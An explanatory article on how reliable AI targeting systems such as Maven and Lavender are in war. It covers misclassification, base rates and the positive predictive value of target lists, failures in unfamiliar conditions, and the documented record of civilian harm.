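# Reliability of AI targeting algorithms under hacking, miscalculation and failure in combat

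## How a targeting algorithm reaches a firing decision

A targeting algorithm is software that detects, classifies, ranks or selects possible targets from sensor or intelligence data. Armed forces use it to search satellite images and drone video for military equipment, to score people as suspected fighters and to sort long lists of targets by priority. In some weapons it also starts the attack. Armed forces value its speed because sensors now collect far more material than analysts can review. But a wrong output can lead to the deaths of people who were not lawful targets. Causes of error include misrecognition, old data, unfamiliar terrain or weather, and enemies who deceive or hack the system.

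One such system already in wide use is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, begun by the US Department of Defense in 2017. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes it as a government-owned platform developed by Palantir. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts. Defense officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign of 2026. That is about one target every three minutes. The figure does not measure how many of those targets the system and its users had identified correctly. By September 2026, a Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

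### One target, from sensor to weapon

Targeting a truck-mounted missile launcher at the edge of a wood, for example, starts with collection. Staff decide where a satellite or drone should look, and the sensor returns an ordinary photograph or a radar image, which can be taken at night and through cloud. In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, written around mid-2023, US Army targeting officer Christopher Chabrier-Montijo described what his headquarters did with such images. BAS-T (Broad Area Surveillance – Targeting) is a set of detection algorithms within Maven that can go through hundreds of kilometres of imagery at once.

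Detection and classification usually happen together. The algorithm draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each one a label and a confidence score. Developers choose the possible labels in advance; the BAS-T list includes missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and surface vessels. An object not on the list gets either no box or the label of something it resembles.

The confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that indicates how strongly the model's calculation supports the label. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score below which the system discards a detection, and that choice affects how many detections the analyst sees. Suppose the model returns five boxes labelled "launcher", with scores of 0.95, 0.82, 0.61, 0.44 and 0.30. The analyst sees two boxes if the threshold is 0.8 and four if it is 0.4.

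A lower threshold catches more real launchers but also produces more false positives, which are people or objects wrongly marked as targets. Which error is worse depends on the use. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026), a study of object detectors, proposes lowering the threshold when the image is poor so that an automated car does not miss a pedestrian. That makes sense for a car, where a false alarm usually causes some needless braking. In targeting, the same rule would mean that when the image is worst, the people who order strikes are shown the most doubtful objects.

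The launcher may drive off, so the system next has to track it. Tracking software links detections from successive images into one track, with a position and a time of last sighting. If it joins two vehicles into a single track, the label "launcher" passes to the wrong truck. When the target is a person, the software may track an object linked to them instead. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system, which reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. Such a system locates the phone, and the person's presence is only inferred.

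Fusion then adds other intelligence to the track, such as intercepted communications, informants' reports and databases of known sites. An outdated entry can make the combined file wrong. According to a UN fact-finding mission, the United States struck a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 without having updated the building's entry in its targeting databases. Sometimes fusion also produces the target itself. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Israeli system Lavender combines calling patterns, messaging metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person, then ranks people by score. The paper notes that most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. If that description is right, a person can become a possible target without any sensor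 having seen a weapon. The ranking has no natural cut-off point, so here too somebody has to choose how far down the list possible targets extend.

In Chabrier-Montijo's account, analysts and artillery intelligence officers first check each detection against three documents the commander has approved: a list of the most valuable kinds of target, standards that a report must meet before it counts as a target, and a table of how to attack each kind. Detections that pass these checks go to Maven's Target Workbench, which holds them in order of priority and sends them on. So the commander has made part of the decision in advance, in general terms, and the staff and the software apply it to this particular launcher.

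Approval is the point at which an officer with the authority to do so says yes or no. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes Maven as carrying a strike request through the chain of command. The officer must also apply the law of armed conflict, whose main rules on attacks stand in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Four terms are enough to begin with:

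- Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm to expect from it is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to verify the target and spare civilians.
- An indiscriminate attack is one that nobody has directed at a specific military objective, or one whose means or effects the attacker cannot direct or limit as the law requires.

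The last step is the attack. The target's details go electronically to an artillery unit's fire-control computer or to an air operations centre. In a January 2023 exercise, according to the Field Artillery Association account, the corps sent BAS-T detections to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds, and a B-52 bomber dropped live bombs on a range in North Carolina. Analysts assess the damage afterwards, and the same target can return to the queue as a result.

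### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Two kinds of system use this chain, and they differ in whether a person takes the last steps. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Lundgren and Wood, 2026, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*). A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for people who then decide whether to attack.

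The definition of an autonomous weapon does not mention AI. Lundgren and Wood point out that it is broad enough to cover missile interceptors and even landmines. In 2026, a UN expert group agreed on similar wording for *lethal* autonomous weapons, adding that the system can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find this too broad as well, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill.

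Israel's Harpy is an established autonomous weapon that attacks radar transmitters. It chooses the specific transmitter itself, within limits that people set before launch. A weapon of this type does everything from detection to attack on board. The threshold is already fixed and no one sees the score, so a false positive leads to an attack unless something interrupts it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the user has to make the legal judgements of distinction and proportionality before activation, and that these can go out of date while the weapon is still searching.

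Maven is an example of decision support, and Probasco describes it that way. In such a system, a false positive harms no one until a person accepts and acts on it.

The two categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. Switching modes moves the same equipment from one category to the other. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the setting, the rules of engagement and the chain of authority can determine a system's category as much as its design does.

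Human approval makes decision support safer, but the person who approves still depends on the software in at least three ways.

The first is selection. An officer sees only the detections that passed the threshold, so she can reject a supposed launcher that turns out to be a lorry, but she cannot question what the system left out. That includes launchers the model missed, which is a military problem, and civilians it missed near a real launcher, which is a legal and moral one. Blanchard and Bruun add that this filtering is deliberate, because designers build these systems to give a reduced picture of the battlefield.

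An officer who doubts a detection will want to check it against other evidence, which is increasingly held in the same platform. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" separate IT systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Using one interface saves time and reduces copying errors, but the evidence used to check a detection may then come from the same feeds and processing as the detection itself.

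Time is the third. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven in exercises matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, and that army leaders hope to reach a thousand decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed, together with the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, can leave the operator with only nominal oversight, at which point the decision-support system is effectively an autonomous weapon.

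Human approval still has value. Analysts at the XVIII Airborne Corps accept or reject individual detections, and their corrections help improve later versions of the model. Probasco stresses that the manual process Maven replaced was slow and could also introduce errors. The protection approval gives depends on whether the reviewer has independent evidence, time to examine it and real freedom to refuse. An autonomous weapon is not always more troubling than a system that recommends targets. Wood and colleagues argue that a weapon with narrow limits set by people for a specific mission mainly raises the question of how often it errs, whereas target recommendations can also lead people to hand over the judgement about who may die.

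### What reliability means

Either way, the firing decision depends heavily on whether the software is reliable. Blanchard and Bruun use an engineering definition, in which a reliable system functions as intended for a given time in a given environment. This definition is sound, but it does not specify what testers should measure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into four properties drawn from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. The paper covers AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks in several steps, so applying its scheme to target recognition is an analogy, though a fairly close one.

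Consistency means that the system does the same thing under the same conditions. It is measured by running each task several times, taking the success rate *p* and computing (2*p* − 1)². A system that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A system that fails every time also scores 1. The measure is designed to ignore whether the answer is right, because a steady error is easier to find and plan around than an erratic one.

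Robustness is how well an algorithm maintains its performance when conditions change. It is measured as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. A detector that finds 90% of launchers in clear weather and 63% in haze would score 0.7. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed one of Maven's algorithms getting worse as the weather shifted, and had worked with the developers to improve it.

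Predictability concerns the confidence score. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 contain launchers. Correct detections should also score higher than wrong ones. A threshold depends entirely on this second quality, because it cannot separate correct detections from wrong ones if their scores are similar.

Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, by how bad the failures are. They multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtract the result from 1. A plain accuracy figure, by contrast, counts mistaking a missile launcher for a howitzer and mistaking a school bus for a missile launcher as one error each. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

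In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. The tests did not include image detectors in weapons, so the result does not transfer to them. It does show that a high accuracy figure, which a supplier is most likely to quote, can leave these four properties unknown.

The scheme by Rabanser and colleagues covers natural variation and accidental faults but excludes deliberate attacks, which is a serious limit in war. Haze, a damaged lens or a mislabelled training image causes failures at a rate that testers can estimate by sampling conditions like those in which the system will operate. An enemy instead looks for an input that makes the system fail, uses it as often as possible, and looks for another when the defenders repair the fault. A detector that errs on one ordinary image in a hundred may therefore err nearly every time on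 images that an enemy has arranged. Accidental and deliberate failures often have the same cause, though. If a detector mistakes a certain pattern of shadow for a launcher, an enemy who learns of it can paint that pattern.

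## Misclassification and what small error rates become at scale

Even when no enemy interferes, a targeting algorithm marks some non-targets (false positives) and misses some real targets. Sensitivity is the share of real targets it marks, and specificity is the share of non-targets it leaves alone. An algorithm with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity misses one real target in ten and wrongly marks one non-target in twenty.

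An officer with a list of marked people needs to know something else, namely how many of them really are targets. That share is the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the two rates above and also on the base rate, which is the share of real targets in the population that the algorithm searches:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

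The top of the fraction counts the correct marks, and the bottom counts all marks, correct and wrong.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical city of one million people, 2%, or 20,000, are lawful targets. Software with 90% sensitivity correctly marks 18,000 of them. With 95% specificity, it also wrongly marks 5% of the 980,000 people who are not targets, or 49,000 people. It marks 67,000 people in total, and the share who are targets, called the positive predictive value (PPV), is about 27%. Raising specificity to 99% cuts the wrong marks to 9,800 and raises the PPV to about 65%, so about one in three marked people is still not a target. A PPV of 90% would require a specificity of about 99.8%.

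Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The first three rows below show invented results for one model in this city at three thresholds. The last row shows the better model.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct marks | Missed targets | Wrong marks | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 95% | 90% | 19,000 | 1,000 | 98,000 | 16% |
| Middle threshold | 90% | 95% | 18,000 | 2,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
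| High threshold | 60% | 99.5% | 12,000 | 8,000 | 4,900 | 71% |
| Better model | 90% | 99% | 18,000 | 2,000 | 9,800 | 65% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds 1,000 more real targets but wrongly marks 49,000 more people. A supplier could truthfully call the middle setting 94.9% accurate, since it classifies 949,000 of the million people correctly, but software that marked nobody would be 98% accurate by the same measure.

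The base rate matters as much as the model. If the same software, at the middle setting, searched a group in which half the members were targets, its PPV would be about 95%. This is one reason why a good result on a test set full of tanks is a poor guide to how the software will perform when searching a city. The base rate can also fall during a war. If half of the 20,000 targets in the example were dead or captured, the software would make 9,000 correct marks and still make 49,000 wrong ones, for a PPV of about 16%. If commanders then wanted a longer list, the quickest way to get one would be to lower the threshold, which would reduce the PPV further.

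### The reported account of Lavender

Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people as suspected fighters, is the best-known reported case of screening on this scale. The main source is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets.

According to these officers, Lavender's developers gave it data on known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which traits those operatives shared, then searched for those traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a risk score from 1 to 100.

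Some of the errors began in the training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team applied the label "Hamas operative" loosely, including to civil defence workers. A model trained on such examples will treat a civil servant's communication habits as signs of a fighter. Other sources said Lavender also wrongly marked police officers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that had once been an operative's.

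At first the army used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found it 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. Four of the six sources said Lavender marked about 37,000 people. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that this number was the peak and that the total changed with the threshold. On days without enough targets, he said, they attacked at a lower threshold.

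B. also said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm from the voice that it was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

One source said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, and another said up to 15. B. recalled that the limit started at 15, fell to five and then rose again. The sources said the army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders. These limits raise a question of proportionality, but they also affect how many civilians a classification error can kill, because the reported strikes hit family homes, usually at night.

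The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account in a written reply to the Guardian, with which +972 had shared its material. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It wrote that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each one. It also rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

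The two accounts of review could both be true, since the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. The accounts do contradict each other on what the software does, and some of the evidence against the IDF's denial comes from the army itself. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, of which +972 Magazine obtained footage, the head of an army data science centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He did not call the system Lavender, and he stressed that people make the final decisions.

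The testimony about timing is also hard to reconcile. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, yet the reported approval to adopt Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war, and another source said that the full list went into the tracking software some weeks later. Officers in different units may have seen different things. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, notes that outsiders cannot fully verify such claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) concludes more firmly that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. It seems likely that software of this kind scored people and that its output shaped target lists. It is much less certain how closely officers checked each name, and no public documentation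 supports the 90% figure.

### What a 10% error rate can mean

If the reported figure is correct, it estimates positive predictive value, because the checkers drew their sample from people whom Lavender had already marked. The 10% is therefore a share of the people marked, and it would be wrong to apply it to all 2.3 million residents and conclude that Lavender wrongly marked 230,000 people. It would also be wrong to use 90% as the sensitivity in the formula above, because the sample included nobody whom Lavender had passed over and so could not show how many militants it missed.

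If 10% of the 37,000 people marked were marked wrongly, 3,700 people would be misidentified. They would make up less than 0.2% of the whole population, which is an impressive false positive rate for a classifier. A reader who hears only the 10% error rate or only the false positive rate will get a wrong idea of the system.

The estimate of 3,700 is unreliable, though. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone gives a range of about 2,400 to 5,000, and the estimate has other, larger problems.

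A larger problem is that it is unclear what the checkers counted as correct. In one passage, +972 Magazine says they tested whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, but in another it treats the remaining 10% as people who were not in the military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and officials. If the checkers accepted any affiliation, they could have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification, and the share of marked people who were lawful targets would have been below 90%. A checker who relied on the same intercepts and loose definition as the software would also tend to repeat its mistakes.

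The threshold also moved after the check. Names added when the threshold drops have lower scores than those already on the list, so they are probably wrong more often. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the first 20,000 names are correct but only 60% of the next 17,000 are. The PPV of the whole list is then 76%, and a test of the first batch would not reveal the drop.

The figure also does not cover errors made between identifying a target and bombing him. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a target had given to a son, a brother or some other man. +972 Magazine also reports that officers struck houses when the intended person was not inside, because they had not checked in real time. If the label is right 90% of the time, the phone belongs to the right person 95% of the time, the person is at home 90% of the time, and these errors are independent, only about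 77% of strikes hit the person they should.

The check for a male voice could do little about these problems. In the invented city, removing every woman and girl from the list would at best halve the wrong marks and raise the PPV from 27% to 42%. The check would still miss wrongly marked men, such as a target's brother. If a reviewer with independent evidence removed nine in ten wrong marks and mistakenly removed only one in twenty real targets, the list would shrink to 17,100 targets and 4,900 others, with a PPV of 78%. A second check can therefore help more than a better model, provided that its errors differ from the software's. Reviewers under pressure may not perform this well.

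The error rate does not count civilians who die next to a correctly identified target. An officer called A. gave the hypothetical case of one operative at home with ten civilians. If 90 of 100 such strikes have correctly identified targets, those 90 kill 90 operatives and 900 civilians, and the ten mistaken strikes kill 110 civilians. Perfect classification would prevent only the 110 deaths from mistaken strikes. This is a reason to doubt +972's stronger claim that thousands of people died because of the program's decisions. According to the sources, commanders had decided to treat every member of the military wing as a target regardless of rank, to strike them at home and to use unguided bombs on the junior ones. Lavender supplied the names that let them do this on such a scale.

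### Does software err less than people?

The case for AI targeting starts with human error. Analysts get tired and miss things, and soldiers may be frightened or want revenge. B. said he had no added value himself, but he also trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Software applies the same rule to the last image of a shift as to the first. It could also help analysts notice civilians near a target. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel's military credits the Gospel, a system that marks buildings and equipment, with identifying targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties, and that critics call it unproven at best.

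The argument is plausible in principle, but a fair test would have to give people and software the same images, under the same time limits, and count both kinds of error. Little public evidence meets that standard. The best-known comparison dates from February 2024, when Bloomberg's Katrina Manson reported that people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less often in snow. Those figures should not be used to judge today's Maven, whose algorithms have had years of correction and retraining. More recent accounts of Maven, such as Terrill's and Harper's, give numbers of users and targets but no error rate. The gap may have closed or reversed since 2024, but the public evidence is not enough to tell.

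Maven could still have been useful in 2024 despite its lower score. Suppose that 1,000 tanks are spread over a large area and analysts have time to examine only a tenth of the images. With 84% sensitivity, they would find about 84 tanks. Software that searches every image with 60% sensitivity would find about 600. An army may well prefer the software, particularly if analysts then check each detection. The software finds more tanks because it examines more images, but it will also produce more false detections for the same reason. The published percentages for tanks don't include a false positive rate or measure the ability to tell fighters from civilians.

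A strike in Syria illustrates the difference between detecting an object and identifying a target. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019, most surveillance was focused on his compound near the village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the error was treating it as a threat. The software's greater sensitivity gave the commander the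 opportunity to make that error.

Software with a lower error rate can still make more mistakes if it names many more targets. +972 Magazine reports that in Israel's earlier wars, the list of people whom the army might bomb at home contained a few dozen senior operatives, each of whom officers investigated individually. Suppose that such a manual process yields 50 names and is wrong 20% of the time, while software yields 10,000 names and is wrong only 10% of the time. The manual list contains 10 wrong names, and the software's list contains 1,000. Defenders can reply that the larger list also contains 9,000 real targets, which may shorten a war or save the army's own soldiers. That is a serious argument for the larger campaign, but a lower error rate per name is not enough to show that AI spares civilians. An armed force can use better software to make fewer mistakes on the same number of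 targets, or to strike many more targets with the same care or less. RUSI grants that AI could refine targeting but judges that Israel's use of it in Gaza has been more about speed than accuracy.

### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

If more accurate targeting spares civilians, casualty records might show it. Shabibi looked for this effect in an analysis that The Intercept published in November 2026 with Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version on Airwars' own site, follows Manson's reporting in dating the arrival of Maven's AI at Baledogle airbase in Somalia to December 2017. Maven's developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

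The design is a simple before-and-after comparison of alleged American strikes, and the minimum civilian deaths Airwars documented from them, in the two years on either side of that month. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the article, strikes rose from 64 to 153 and minimum civilian deaths from 25 to 79. Airwars recorded civilians killed or injured in roughly one strike in seven before Maven and in more than one in five afterwards.

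The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. Before Maven there were 0.39 documented deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, about 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher toll per strike, which rose by about a third.

Even the rise in the share of harmful strikes is weaker evidence than it looks. The share went from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to slightly more than one in five of 153 (between 31 and 33). If the true rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four, so the data are compatible with a real worsening but do not establish one.

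The pace of US strikes in Somalia and the rules governing them had both changed before Maven arrived in December 2017. In March, President Trump designated parts of the country "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era restrictions that had required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2019). Amnesty International found that the annual rate of strikes tripled from April, according to Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a later investigation by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, which also linked civilian casualties to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept.

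Presidential policy also explains the longer record of strikes in Somalia far better than the availability of software does. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term, 51 under Joe Biden and at least 190 so far in Trump's second term. The number fell by three quarters under Biden, although the Pentagon kept developing and using Maven in those years.

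These changes also make the comparison less clear, because the "before" period includes more than a year under the old rules and then about nine months under the new ones. A sharper test would compare only those nine months with the period that followed, but with so few strikes it would have little statistical power. Another would compare Somalia with a country where the rules loosened in the same way but Maven was absent. Iraq and Syria would not work because Maven arrived there in the same month.

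The casualty counts also have weaknesses. They cover alleged strikes, which can be attributed to the wrong party. Space Daily reported that Amnesty cut the number of strikes in its report from eight to five after a Pentagon official pointed out that American aircraft could not have carried out three of them. The Pentagon also disputed the other five and maintained that it had killed no civilians, while The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty had documented 14 deaths in those five strikes. Closer attention from investigators after 2017 could have raised the documented toll, and poor access to areas controlled by the armed group al-Shabaab could have kept it too low in both periods.

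Maven may still have contributed to the deaths. The increase in strikes is a rival explanation, but it may itself be a result of AI, since software that finds more possible targets gives commanders more to attack. Adjusting for the number of strikes would then remove part of the effect under study. It is equally possible that Maven reduced the harm per strike compared with what the looser rules would otherwise have caused. The Intercept article acknowledges the other factors, and its more careful claim is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The numbers support that claim, but they cannot show that Maven raised the death toll.

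To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to know which strikes relied on Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses that. The number for Iraq and Syria is classified. Even an official acknowledgement may not help much. After American strikes on more than 85 targets in those two countries in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets, according to Airwars. The strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) calls him the first civilian killed in strikes that officials acknowledged as AI-assisted, but Central Command later said it "did not know".

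## Failure in conditions the system was not trained for

Measured sensitivity and specificity hold only in conditions like those of the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used. It is common in war because armies move to new terrain, seasons change, shells damage vehicles and the enemy hides. It takes three main forms, called here new inputs, changed proportions and changed meaning.

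New inputs are the most obvious way that combat can differ from training. If developers train a tank detector on desert images and an army uses it in a snowy forest, the right label is still "tank", but the images look unlike anything in the training set.

A targeting algorithm can become less reliable when it meets familiar objects in different proportions. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes an argument she heard from people involved in American planning for a Pacific war. They argued that once civilian ships have had time to leave an area of sea, almost everything left in it is hostile, so even a crude ship detector would be good enough. For example, a detector that marks 90% of warships and wrongly marks 10% of civilian vessels would make 81 correct marks and one wrong one among 90 warships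 and 10 civilian boats. If fishing crews never heard a warning to leave and the area held 10 warships and 90 civilian boats, the same detector would make nine correct marks and nine wrong ones.

When a sign comes to indicate something else, the change is harder to notice because the sign itself looks the same. According to Wood and colleagues, Lavender counts frequent changes of residence towards a person's risk score. Moving often may have indicated something about a person before the war, but the war then drove most of Gaza's population from their homes. It is not publicly known whether the Israeli army adjusted the score for this.

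Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts an older case from the 2003 Iraq war, in which an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. A British inquiry blamed several factors, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing and the Tornado's failure to broadcast its identification signal. A missing signal normally suggests that an aircraft is not friendly, but this aircraft belonged to an ally. The Patriot used rules written by engineers, so this was not strictly a shift away from training data, but a learned model can fail in the same way.

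### How an average hides the weather

Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 30% of the time in snow. If 10% of the test images show snow, its accuracy on the test is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 30 = 88.5%. In a winter campaign where 80% of the images show snow, the same detector's accuracy is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 30 = 43%.

An officer who knows only the 88.5% cannot work out the 43%, because a detector that is right 88.5% of the time in any weather would get the same test result. Anyone with the two separate figures and a weather forecast can calculate the expected accuracy, but only for conditions that somebody thought to test.

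The average also gives the supplier little reason to fix the problem. If retraining raises accuracy in snow from 30% to 70%, the test result rises by four points, to 92.5%, while accuracy in the winter campaign rises by 32 points, to 75%.

### What happened to Maven and other systems

Maven's failures in unfamiliar conditions are the best documented in the field. Its developers trained the early algorithms mostly on drone footage from the Middle East and Somalia. Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, told The Wire China in 2026 that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert were only 30% accurate or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book, puts the earlier success rate in Afghanistan at 70%.

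The algorithms failed again after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. According to Manson, they could not recognise tanks or objects in snow, or tanks that had lost their turrets, which made them useless for assessing damage after a strike. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. American staff then gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms. The scores then began to recover.

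This recovery favours AI targeting because it shows that an army can restore accuracy lost on new inputs if it can collect and label enough new images. But retraining took time and could start only after the war began. Manson notes that speed matters most in the opening days, when the algorithms are least likely to suit the terrain and the enemy's equipment. Errors also remained after retraining. The review of her book reports that long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would give analysts 1,000 false detections to reject.

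The figure usually quoted for Maven in bad weather comes from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, which also gave overall accuracy as 84% for soldiers and roughly 60% for Maven. The Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine’s battlefields* reports that Maven's accuracy for tanks dropped to 30% in snow. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts accuracy below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility generally. The narrower claim about tanks in snow is safer. Neither article gives the soldiers' accuracy in snow, which hides tanks from people too, so it is unclear how much of the drop is peculiar to the software. Like the other 2024 figures, the snow figure is weak evidence of how Maven performs today.

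An experimental US Air Force targeting program scored even lower in a test. It first worked with images from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it was then given images from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. Defense One reported his talk in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) included in its news digest that December.

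In this case, the program was 90% confident in its answers but only 25% accurate in a test. It is often misremembered as a fall from 90% accuracy in testing to 25% in the field, and Livingstone's article also places the 25% figure "in real conditions". Simpson blamed the training data, but he did not separate the effects of the angle and the number of missiles, which changed at the same time.

Better training data is hard to get. Defense One points out that armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, and that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much scarcer than pictures of pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with synthetic images generated from real ones. These can supply a missing angle, but only if someone has noticed that it is missing. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy in recognising Chinese ships is still unsatisfactory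 despite an enormous data collection effort that began in 2023, and that a drop of spray can disrupt tracking on a vessel with only one camera.

The enemy also changes the inputs on purpose. In March 2026 Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged, according to Air Force Times. He was referring to ordinary concealment, not to patterns computed to defeat a particular model. Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting works in large offensives, when vehicles are out in the open. His figure is one manufacturer's estimate of the share of targets detected. It is not backed by a published trial and does not cover false positives. His company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator.

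### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Most of the AI on Ukrainian attack drones is used for terminal guidance, also called last-mile targeting, which is easier than finding a camouflaged vehicle. Pilots fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that usually carry explosives, by watching live video from the drone's camera. Russian jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone shortly before impact, and terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without it.

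A drone pilot marks the target on the video. The software stores the target's appearance, looks for a match in each new frame and steers the drone towards it. If jamming cuts the video or the control signal, the drone carries on towards the marked target. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) compares this function to autofocus on a camera and calls it fairly standard on Ukrainian FPV drones. Under the Pentagon's definition this is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the target, but nobody can intervene once the link is lost.

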